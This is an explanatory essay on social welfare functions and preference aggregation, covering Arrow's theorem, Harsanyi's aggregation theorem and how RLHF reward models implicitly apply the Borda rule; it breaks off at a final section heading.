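# Social welfare functions as a way to turn many people's values into one AI objective

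## What a social welfare function is, its main forms and the information each needs

A social welfare function ranks possible outcomes for a group based on how good each outcome is for each member. Economists developed the idea from the 1930s onwards to compare policies that help some people and hurt others. Philosophers use it to state theories of distributive justice precisely, and some AI researchers propose it as a training objective for systems that act for many people.

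A social welfare function usually takes a list of utilities as input. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, or for how strongly that person prefers it. With ordinal utility, only the ranking matters, so scores of 3 and 2 mean the same as scores of 300 and 2. With cardinal utility, the sizes of differences also matter, so a person can gain twice as much from one change as from another. Neither kind relates one person's numbers to another's. That requires an interpersonal comparison of utility levels, gains or losses. Much of the theory concerns which of these comparisons a given rule needs and whether they can be justified.

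### Two functions with one name

Burk (1938), in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics*, introduced a function that scores outcomes for one group of people whose preferences are already known. Burk changed his surname to Bergson, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), so it is known as the Bergson–Samuelson function. It assigns a number E(x) to every allocation x of goods and work. Which allocations score high is a value judgement left to the user. Samuelson held that "any possible opinion is admissible" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005, *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*).

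Bergson and Samuelson mostly worked with functions that respect the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. They also required that two options rank equally when everyone is indifferent between them. Under that requirement, the score depends on the allocation only through people's utilities, so it can be written as E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)). The utilities are ordinal labels. If someone multiplies all of person 2's numbers by ten, W must change to divide them by ten before combining them, so the ranking of allocations stays the same.

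Such a function therefore needs no interpersonal comparison of utility, though it still needs some judgement about who should get what. Fleurbaey and Mongin show how both can hold, using a rule that scores allocations of goods. For each person, the rule finds the fraction of the total stock that he or she would like exactly as much as his or her own share. The smallest of these fractions is the allocation's score. If Ann likes her share as much as 40% of everything and Bob likes his as much as 30%, the score is 0.3. The rule compares people in terms of goods, uses only each person's own preferences, and makes nobody a dictator.

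In 1950, Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* used the same name for something more demanding, and his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) made that meaning standard. Arrow's social welfare function is a rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking. With three people, three options and ties allowed, each person has 13 possible rankings, so the rule must give a group ranking for each of 2,197 combinations. Arrow described the rule as, in effect, a method for choosing which Bergson function to apply. Amartya Sen later extended the framework so that the rule could take utilities instead of rankings, and the formulas people now associate with the term belong to that extension.

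### The main formulas

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the utilities of n people in some outcome.

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum u₁ + … + uₙ. For a fixed population the average gives the same ranking.
- Prioritarian welfare is a sum of transformed utilities, with a transformation that gives gains to the worse-off more weight. A common choice is u₁ʳ + … + uₙʳ with r between 0 and 1; r = ½ gives the sum of square roots.
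- Maximin ranks outcomes by the lowest utility, min(u₁, …, uₙ).
- Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the next worst-off person, then the next. Maximin treats (5, 5) and (5, 9) as equal, while leximin prefers (5, 9).
- Nash welfare is the product (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is a fixed zero point for person i.

An example with two people and four options is enough to show how these rules differ. The table sets the zero points at 0 and marks the winner in each column.

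| Option | Utilities | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16, 1 | **17** | 5.00 | 16 | 1 |
| Q | 14, 2 | 16 | **5.16** | 28 | 2 |
| R | 9, 4 | 13 | 5.00 | **36** | 4 |
| S | 5, 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 25 | **5** |

The columns are linked by the power mean, whose exponent p sets how averse the ranking is to inequality, with lower values more averse. For positive utilities, it is [(u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the average. Between 0 and 1 it ranks outcomes as the prioritarian sum does. As p approaches 0, uᵖ comes close to 1 + p·ln u, so the ranking approaches one by the sum of logarithms. That sum is the logarithm of the product, so the limit at 0 ranks outcomes by Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the term for the smallest utility dominates the sum and the mean approaches the minimum. In the example, P ranks first from p = 1 down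 to about 0.7, Q from there to about 0.33, R from there to about −2.6, and S below that.

Logarithms and negative powers make sense only when everyone's utility is above zero, and someone has to choose where zero lies. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) allows zero and negative utilities, so it defines this family of functions only for positive exponents, with a separate weight on utilities below zero.

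### What each formula has to compare

Temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit is the same information in different numbers, and a sound conclusion about the weather should not depend on the choice. Sen's framework applies that test to welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. One first decides which rescalings of utility leave the real information untouched, then requires the group ranking to stay the same under all of them. Applying several rescalings to the four options gives these winners:

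| Rescaling | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R | S |
| Person 2 times 10 | S | R | R | Q |
| Person 2 plus 10 | P | P | P | Q |
| Both times 10 | P | Q | R | S |
| Both plus 10 | P | P | Q | S |
| Square root of both | Q | R | R | S |

Moving one person's zero does not change the answer the sum gives, because adding a constant to person 2's utilities raises all four totals equally. Changing one person's unit does change the answer. Utilitarian welfare therefore requires that the size of one person's gain be comparable with the size of another's loss, but it does not require information about who is better off.

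Maximin and leximin have the opposite requirements. S still ranks first after applying the same order-preserving transformation, such as the square root, to both people's numbers, but a change to person 2's numbers alone makes Q rank first. These rules need comparisons of level, meaning who is worse off than whom, but not the sizes of gains.

Prioritarian welfare needs more information than either. Multiplying both people's scales by the same factor doesn't change how the sum of square roots ranks the options, but adding the same constant to both changes the choice from Q to P. The power version therefore needs comparable gains, comparable levels and a meaningful common zero.

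Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities, so it needs no exchange rate between their units. Doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's. If only person 2's unit changes, making their utilities ten times larger, every product grows tenfold and R still has the largest. But shifting a zero point can change the winner, so Nash welfare depends on where each person's zero is set.

### Arrow's theorem

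Arrow allowed none of these comparisons. In his framework the rule sees rankings and nothing else, and he asked what a reasonable rule could do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in the form that has become standard:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
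- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends on individual preferences between x and y, not on where people place some third option.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five.

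Majority voting can violate social ordering. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda rule avoids cycles by awarding points for position, which amounts to ranking an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, but it violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With points running from four for first place to one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

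A two-person version of the argument, which Fleurbaey and Mongin adapt from Samuelson, shows why a rule that considers only who prefers which option makes one person a dictator. Suppose the options are R (9, 4), P (16, 1) and a new option, T (17, 3). Person 1 prefers both P and T to R, and person 2 prefers R to both, so the rule must rank P and T the same way against R. They cannot both tie with R, because then they would tie with each other, and both people prefer T to P. So either both beat R and person 1 wins the disagreement, or both lose and person 2 wins. The rule must settle every other disagreement with the same pattern in the same person's favor, which makes that person a dictator. This short version assumes outright that only the pattern of preferences matters. Arrow's proof is deeper because he derives that restriction from his other conditions.

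Arrow's theorem does not apply to the Bergson–Samuelson function, which is written for a single set of preferences. Arrow's independence condition requires consistency between rankings for different sets of preferences, so it does not constrain such a function. Samuelson (2004), in *Abram Bergson*, complained that non-specialists had taken the theorem as a proof against a "quite different animal". In 1976, critics responded with impossibility theorems for a single set of preferences, but these assume directly that two pairs of options with the same pattern of preferences must rank the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show how strong that assumption is. If Peter is rich and Paul is destitute, Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself and Peter opposes it. The same is true if Paul is rich and Peter is destitute, so a rule based only on preferences must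 judge both transfers alike.

Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Samuelson was right about what the theorem covers, and the Peter and Paul case supports them. They add that his function was useless for policy as he left it, because he never specified its shape. Samuelson's way around the theorem also helps little when a designer must fix a procedure before knowing what people want, because the designer then needs a rule for many possible sets of preferences, which is Arrow's problem.

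### Sen's way out

Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility persists with cardinal utility if utilities can't be compared between people. Independence requires the rule to rank P against R using only the utilities for those two options, which for person 2 are 1 and 4. Without interpersonal comparisons, person 2's scale has no fixed unit or zero, so 0 and 3,000 would carry the same information. The gap could be measured against a third option, but independence rules that out. The only usable information in the two numbers is therefore that person 2 prefers R.

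Comparing utilities across people removes Arrow's impossibility. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) stressed that even ordinal comparisons of who is better off are enough, while cardinal utility alone changes nothing. Maximin satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, when utility levels are comparable, and the sum of utilities does so when gains are comparable. On this view, the theorem describes what happens when a rule has too little information, and voting falls short as a measure of welfare because ballots contain no interpersonal comparisons.

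Arrow left out comparisons between people because he held, with most economists of his generation, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The strength of that objection depends on what utility measures. If it is a feeling that only the person having it can observe, comparison is hard to justify. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, one could compare people by treating everyone's best outcomes as equal and everyone's worst outcomes as equal, though people with expensive tastes, or people who have learned to want little, would distort the result. Resources and capabilities are easier to compare, but they don't measure how well a life feels or how far it satisfies a person's wishes.

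Sen argues that rough comparisons are often enough. We can judge without an exact scale that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. In the four-option example, if one unit on person 2's scale is worth k units on person 1's, P has the largest sum for every k below 2. An observer who is sure only that k lies between 0.5 and 1.9 can therefore choose P. If k could be anywhere from 1 to 3, P, Q and R could each come first, but R beats S for every k in that range. The result is an incomplete ranking, which orders two options only when their order is the same on every plausible scale.

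### From many rules to two

Once comparisons are available, the difficulty becomes an excess of candidates. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers asked which rules remain if both levels and gains are comparable across people but the scale has no natural zero. In Blackorby and Bossert's statement of the theorem there are at least three people and four ethical conditions:

- Swapping people's names changes nothing.
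- An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- People whose utility is the same in two outcomes have no influence on how those outcomes rank.
- There is at least one conflict between two people in which the one who will be better off either way does not strictly prevail.

Only leximin and rules of utilitarian type pass. A rule of utilitarian type ranks options by their sum of utilities whenever those sums differ.

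Small changes to the premises determine whether the sum or leximin follows. If one replaces the last condition with continuity, so that tiny changes in utility never make the ranking jump, only the sum remains. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (5, 1,000) above (5, 5) but below (5.01, 5.01). If one keeps the four conditions but allows only comparisons of utility levels, only leximin remains. John Harsanyi's separate argument for the sum starts from choices among gambles.

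Prioritarian rules are missing from the result because of what it treats as measurable, not because of any ethical condition. Without a natural zero, adding ten to everyone's utility in every option must not change a rule's ranking, but it can change the ranking given by the sum of square roots. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, shows how limiting this restriction is. If a rule that uses only such information counts (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, it must count (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equally good too, since these halve and double the same departures from (10, 10). The rule therefore cannot object more strongly to inequality as inequality grows. Given a common zero, such as a level at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, the power family is allowed again. Anyone who cites Deschamps and Gevers against prioritarianism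 therefore has to argue that welfare has no such zero.

### A hard case for each rule

Robert Nozick's utility monster is the standard objection to summing utilities. The monster gains far more utility from any good than other people lose by giving it up, so giving it everything produces the largest total. Defenders reply that the case depends on an enormous interpersonal comparison being true, that real people gain less from each further good as they acquire more, and that readers who recoil may not believe in such a creature. That is a fair answer for policy among human beings, but if a monster did exist, a consistent utilitarian would have to accept the transfer. Prioritarian weighting reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the function adds the square roots of utilities, a utility ten times as large counts for about 3.2 times as much, and a monster with large enough utilities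 can still outweigh everyone else.

Maximin errs in the other direction. Suppose a million people have a welfare level of 100 and one person has a level of 10, and a policy would lower the million to 11 and raise the one to 10.01. Under both maximin and leximin, this policy is an improvement. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, applied it to a society's basic institutions and to primary goods such as income and liberties, so his version does not cover one-off welfare trades like this one. The objection that the loss is large and the gain tiny also requires comparing their sizes across people, which an observer who knows only who is worse off than whom cannot do. But when those sizes are known, a rule that ignores them looks hard to defend.

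The hard part of using Nash welfare is choosing each person's zero point. The formula comes from bargaining theory, which sets the zero at the disagreement point, the outcome if no agreement is reached. A whole society has no obvious disagreement point. One candidate is the worst outcome that others could force on a person, but a world in which everyone else does their utmost to make someone miserable is a strange baseline for a fair settlement. Another candidate is a world without people. But if even one person prefers that world to every alternative, no option improves on the baseline for everyone, so the empty world counts as the best outcome.

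A better baseline limits the damage by setting each person's zero at the outcome the rest would choose if that person did not exist. Suppose n people each value their own existence at 1 and non-existence at 0, and one man's utility is minus the number of them who exist. Without him all n would live, so his zero is −n, and each of the others has a zero of 0. If each of the n lives with probability p, the Nash product is pⁿ × (n − np), which is largest at p = n/(n + 1), or 0.9 when n is nine. The hostile man no longer gets his empty world, but because of his wish each of the others still has a one-in-ten chance of not existing. The method also requires utilities for people in worlds that do not contain them.

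## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding utilities

Deschamps and Gevers derived the sum of utilities by assuming that utilities are comparable between people. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) starts from how people and groups should choose between gambles. A gamble is any option with uncertain results and known probabilities, such as a treatment that works 70% of the time.

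Gambles can measure one person's utility. Suppose Ann would rather live in a city than a town, and rather live in a town than a village. Her utility is set at 1 for the city and 0 for the village. If she is indifferent between the town for certain and a 70% chance of the city (otherwise the village), her utility for the town is 0.7. The same number predicts her other choices. If she treats the town and its equivalent gamble as interchangeable, a coin flip between the town and the village is as good to her as a 35% chance of the city (otherwise the village), and 0.35 is the average of 0.7 and 0. In general, she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

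John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never run in a circle. However good or bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be outweighed. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. This last condition is called independence. Together, the conditions make up expected utility theory, and the resulting scale is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It is cardinal, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, and it does not compare Ann's utility with anyone else's.

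### What the theorem says and why it holds

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences among gambles obey it too.
- The group follows unanimous preferences among gambles. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

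It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with a positive weight for each person. Harsanyi's original third premise was weaker, requiring only that the group be indifferent when everyone is. That still gives a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative, as d'Aspremont and Mongin point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

In outline, unanimity makes the group's utility depend only on people's expected utilities, and expected utility theory makes that dependence linear. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs only school algebra. Both people's utilities run from 0 to 1, and V(a, b) is the group's utility when the first person has utility a and the second has utility b, with V(0, 0) = 0.

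1. One coin flip leads to (a, b) or (0, 0). Another leads to (a, 0) or (0, b). Each person faces the same chances in both flips, so everyone is indifferent and the group must be too.
2. The group values each flip at the average of its two outcomes. So ½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), which means V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
3. Both people are indifferent between (a, 0) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. So V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0), and in the same way V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).
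4. Therefore V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, where w₁ is V(1, 0) and w₂ is V(0, 1).

The proof assumes that people's outcomes can be recombined freely, so that (a, 0) is possible whenever (a, b) is. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but did not state it until 1992. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add that his original proof contains a mistake. Later authors proved the result in other ways, some without assuming free recombination. The dispute today is about the premises and what the conclusion means.

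### What the other rules cost

A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each of two people an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to a sure (4, 4).

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | Coin flip | Sure (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 10 | 10 | **10** | 8 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Minimum of expected utilities | 0 | 0 | **5** | 4 |

A group that maximises the expected minimum obeys expected utility theory but picks the option that both members consider worse. Other inequality-averse rules do the same when applied to final outcomes. The flip gets 3.16 and the sure option gets 4 under the sum of square roots, and they get 0 and 16 under the product.

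Applying maximin to expected utilities restores unanimity, but the coin flip now scores 5 even though both of its possible results score 0. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a gamble can't be better than every outcome it might lead to. In practice, the group would keep flipping, because after each flip it has an outcome that scores 0, while another flip scores 5.

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that relaxing unanimity slightly also allows only a small departure from adding utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then the group's utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum. Expected maximin requires a large ε. If utilities run from 0 to 10, everyone is indifferent between the coin flip and a sure (5, 5), but the group scores them at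 0 and 5. So ε is 5, and even the closest weighted sum differs from the group's utility by 2.5 for some options. A group that wants to give substantial priority to the worst-off must therefore be willing to override unanimous preferences by a substantial margin.

The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects that the premises look harmless individually, but together imply that the average value of two outcomes equals the value of the average outcome. The premises therefore already exclude any special concern for the worst off. The premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion in this sense, so the objection does not refute the theorem. But it is a good reason to test the premises on cases where they conflict with something people care about.

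### Fair chances and equal results

The economist Peter Diamond criticized the second premise in 1967. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only dose of a medicine. Giving it to the first yields (1, 0) and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). If these outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that a coin flip between them is as good as either one. Diamond held that the flip is better, because it gives both patients a fair chance.

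Defenders of the theorem can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw differs from being passed over, and if being passed over is a harm, the utilities from the direct gift are something like (1, −0.1). The flip then has the higher sum, and the group obeys expected utility theory after all. The philosopher John Broome's reading of the theorem allows this, because it lets a person's good include more than their own preferences. Those who side with Diamond also need to describe the outcomes more fully. If fairness depended only on future chances, the planner would have to flip again as soon as the coin landed. The natural answer is that one fair flip is enough, but this makes the past flip part of the outcome. Free recombination then becomes hard to accept, because the proof would have to consider a patient who is certain to lose a fair draw, and it is unclear what that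 could mean.

Other egalitarians reject the third premise because of how it treats the case in the first step of the proof. A coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives each person the same prospects as a flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the premise makes the group indifferent between them. But the two people always end up equal under the first flip and never under the second. Equal chances and equal results are separate ideals, and *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) reviews cases in which they conflict.

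Harsanyi answers that a group has no interests beyond those of its members. Both people prefer the coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a sure (4, 4), so refusing it for the sake of equality improves neither person's prospects. Critics reply that the two agree only because they don't know who will lose. Everyone knows that one of them will end up with 0 and wish the group had chosen (4, 4). This objection has some force when the losses are terrible, but applied consistently it would also count against vaccinations and surgery, where people accept a small risk of serious harm to improve their prospects.

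### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's gambles are like roulette, where everyone accepts the same probabilities. Most policy choices are more like a horse race, where people can disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks a new drug has an 80% chance of working and Bob thinks it has a 20% chance. Consider a bet that gives Ann a utility of 10 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't, and leaves Bob unaffected. Ann is indifferent between this bet and a certain utility of 8, and Bob is indifferent because neither option affects him. If the group is also indifferent when both of them are, and it gives Ann any weight, it must put the probability at 80%. The same bet for Bob would be worth 2 to him, so giving him any weight would require the group to put the probability at 20%. The group can't use both probabilities, so it must give either Ann or Bob no weight.

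Philippe Mongin proved a general version of this impossibility in the 1990s. The group must therefore give up either unanimity or a single consistent set of beliefs and values.

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues against the unanimity principle because it treats people who agree for conflicting reasons like people who agree for the same reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob can give up a sure (6, 6) for a bet that yields (10, 0) if a drug works and (0, 10) if it fails. Ann thinks the drug has an 80% chance of working, and Bob thinks it has an 80% chance of failing, so each expects 8 from the bet and wants to take it. But the total will fall from 12 to 10 whoever is right, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds, so a group could reasonably decline. One compromise is to follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree on the probabilities.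 This preserves the weighted sum in those cases but does not settle whose beliefs to use in the rest.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps unanimity and works out what it requires of an AI system built to act for two parties with different beliefs, such as two countries. The parties want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that, judged by each party's own beliefs, no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch proves that such a policy must evaluate each party's utility using that party's beliefs. It must also update each party's weight over time, multiplying it by the probability that party gave to what the system has since observed. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the drug works, Ann's weight becomes four times Bob's. A second, independent success under the same beliefs would make it sixteen times Bob's.

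Both would accept this because each expects to gain influence. In effect, they are betting their share of control on their beliefs. If their beliefs are the same, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula. The result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It describes a deal that both would accept in advance, which may not be a fair one. A party that is wrong about the facts ends up with less say over values, even if its interests are no less important than before. Anyone persuaded by Mongin's objection will see this as a reason to doubt the Pareto standard in such cases.

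### The weights

Harsanyi's premises don't determine how much weight each person gets in his formula. The weights can't just be set equal, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Sen also pointed out that the theorem covers one set of preferences at a time, so Ann's weight could change when her tastes do. d'Aspremont and Mongin get fixed, equal weights by requiring that swapping people's utility numbers never affects the group's ranking. That requirement is attractive only if a 5 for Ann means the same as a 5 for Bob, so their approach still needs a way to compare utilities between people.

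Peitler and Schlag derive equal weights without assuming in advance how to compare different people's utilities. They set each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then add the utilities. Their argument combines Harsanyi's premises with anonymity and a relaxed version of Arrow's framework. In one version, the worst and best are chosen from the available options. In the other, they are chosen from everything possible in that setting, so the group's choice may depend on preferences about unavailable options, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

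An example from Pearce (2021) shows how much depends on which outcomes the scale includes. Four children each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child dies of a curable illness under x and is cured under y. If x and y are the only options that count, each of the four healthy children scores x at 1 and y at 0, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which each of those children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scores, and y wins. The wider scale gives the sensible answer, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible. It also treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, which is a moral assumption about how to compare people.

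### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Classical utilitarians wanted to add up well-being, but the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these may be different quantities. Suppose well-being can be measured independently and it is rational to be cautious with it, so that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Then the group maximises the sum of the square roots of well-being, which is a prioritarian rule. It ranks well-being levels of (5, 5) above (10, 0), despite the equal totals. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. It leads to utilitarianism about well-being only if a gamble is better for a person exactly when it has higher expected well-being. Under that condition, betting all of one's well-being on a fair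 game of double or nothing would be just as good as not betting.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes a more definite notion of well-being than anyone had. People can say that one life goes better than another, but before decision theory nobody had settled what makes one improvement twice as large as another. Possible measures include counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or asking how many years in one state are worth a year in another. Harsanyi used choices among gambles, which Greaves considers a legitimate way to make a vague word precise. Sen, however, thought introspection already provides a scale.

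Greaves argues persuasively that Harsanyi made no simple error. But her defence also makes the result less of a victory for utilitarians, since part of it comes from how one decides to measure well-being. The dispute does not affect which options the group should choose under Harsanyi's premises, only whether those choices should be called "utilitarian". It does matter for adding up other numbers, because the theorem gives no support for adding life-satisfaction survey scores unless they also track how people would choose between gambles.

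Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem is a separate argument about someone choosing between societies who would have an equal chance of being each member and having that member's tastes. If this observer obeys expected utility theory, they rank societies by average utility. Rawls denied that someone in that position should rely on probabilities.

### Must an AI that serves everyone maximise a weighted sum?

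Some writers on AI safety have applied the aggregation theorem to a powerful AI system meant to serve all of humanity. They argue that such a system should obey expected utility theory and never choose an option that everyone considers worse than another. They conclude that it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and that adding a separate term for equality would risk a choice that everyone rejects.

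The argument also requires people to have consistent preferences among gambles, which real people often lack. They must agree on the probabilities, or Critch's shifting weights replace the fixed ones. The population and its preferences must also stay fixed, but a powerful AI could influence who is born and what they want. An AI that counts only the people alive today ignores later generations, while one that counts whoever exists at the time could raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

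Even if all of this holds, the theorem does not settle how much weight each person's utility should get. If the AI only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares, it can maximise one person's utility and ignore everyone else's, because it will never choose an option that everyone considers worse than an alternative. The stronger form of unanimity gives everyone a positive weight, but that weight can be arbitrarily small. In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) uses the theorem to argue that someone who cares about several measures of accuracy and fairness should score a prediction algorithm by a weighted sum of utilities defined on those measures. The theorem does not set the weights there either, and he leaves them to moral argument.

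A weighted sum can also give people a reason to oppose an AI that maximises it. Suppose two groups want the same indivisible prize and each would have a 30% chance of winning it in a fight. A coin flip would give each a 50% chance, so both would prefer an AI that flips a coin. But an AI that maximises a weighted sum will give the prize outright to the first group if doing so adds even slightly more to the sum than giving it to the second. The second group would then do better to fight. If the prize would add exactly the same amount either way, the AI may flip a coin, but the flip scores no higher than giving the prize to either group outright.

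## What training on human comparisons already aggregates

Maximising a weighted sum of utilities requires knowing the utilities, and developers of language models don't know them. What they mostly collect is comparisons, which they use in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its usual form:

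1. People see a prompt and two answers from the AI, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives every answer a score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.
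3. The developer trains the AI to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the version from before this training.

The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and that people who choose differently have made random errors. That is reasonable if people are judging which of two proofs is correct. If they want different things, the fitted scores combine their preferences according to a particular voting rule.

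### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Imagine unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) cannot improve the likelihood, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That derivative is proportional to the average of P(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)) over answers z drawn at random from the comparison pool. Therefore:

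average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y, z)

The right side is y's Borda score, which is how often people prefer y to a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is an increasing function of y's reward, and the function is the same for every answer, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

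For example, suppose 51 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | **74.5%** | **0.71** |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The fitted rewards imply that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. The Borda rule generally favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. This is often sensible for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer, because it avoids what many people dislike, though critics complain that it rewards blandness.

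The third step can turn a modest lead into a large one. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.71k), where k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. With k = 5, the odds are multiplied by about 35.

The winner also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. A language model can generate many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to define "close". Some developers replace individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and puts A first.

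Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's 51 supporters claim to rank B last, B's Borda score falls to 49% and A wins with 51%.

### What a choice leaves out

The usual reason to want rewards to track average utility is Harsanyi's theorem. But a Borda score measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much. Suppose 51 of 100 people gain 0.1 from one answer over another, and 49 lose 0.9. Total utility falls by 39. If the 51 gain 0.9 and the 49 lose 0.1, it rises by 41. When people simply pick the answer they prefer, both cases produce the same 51 to 49 split, so no method can distinguish them using these choices alone.

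Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

Real choices contain some information about the intensity of preferences, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, picking the first of two answers with probability σ(β × the utility difference). A higher β makes people more likely to pick the answer they prefer. With β = 5, the answer in the example wins 32% of comparisons in the first case and 69% in the second, so the data now favor the right answer in each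 case.

But this signal stops growing once a preference is strong enough. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an answer and 30% lose 10, with β = 1. Average utility falls by 2.3, yet the answer still wins 51% of comparisons. The people who lose 10 already reject it almost every time, so their choices would look almost the same if they lost 100. For linear utilities and normally distributed differences between answers, Aouad and colleagues prove that RLHF weights people by how variable their choices are, so those with the strongest preferences count least.

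### How much welfare can be lost

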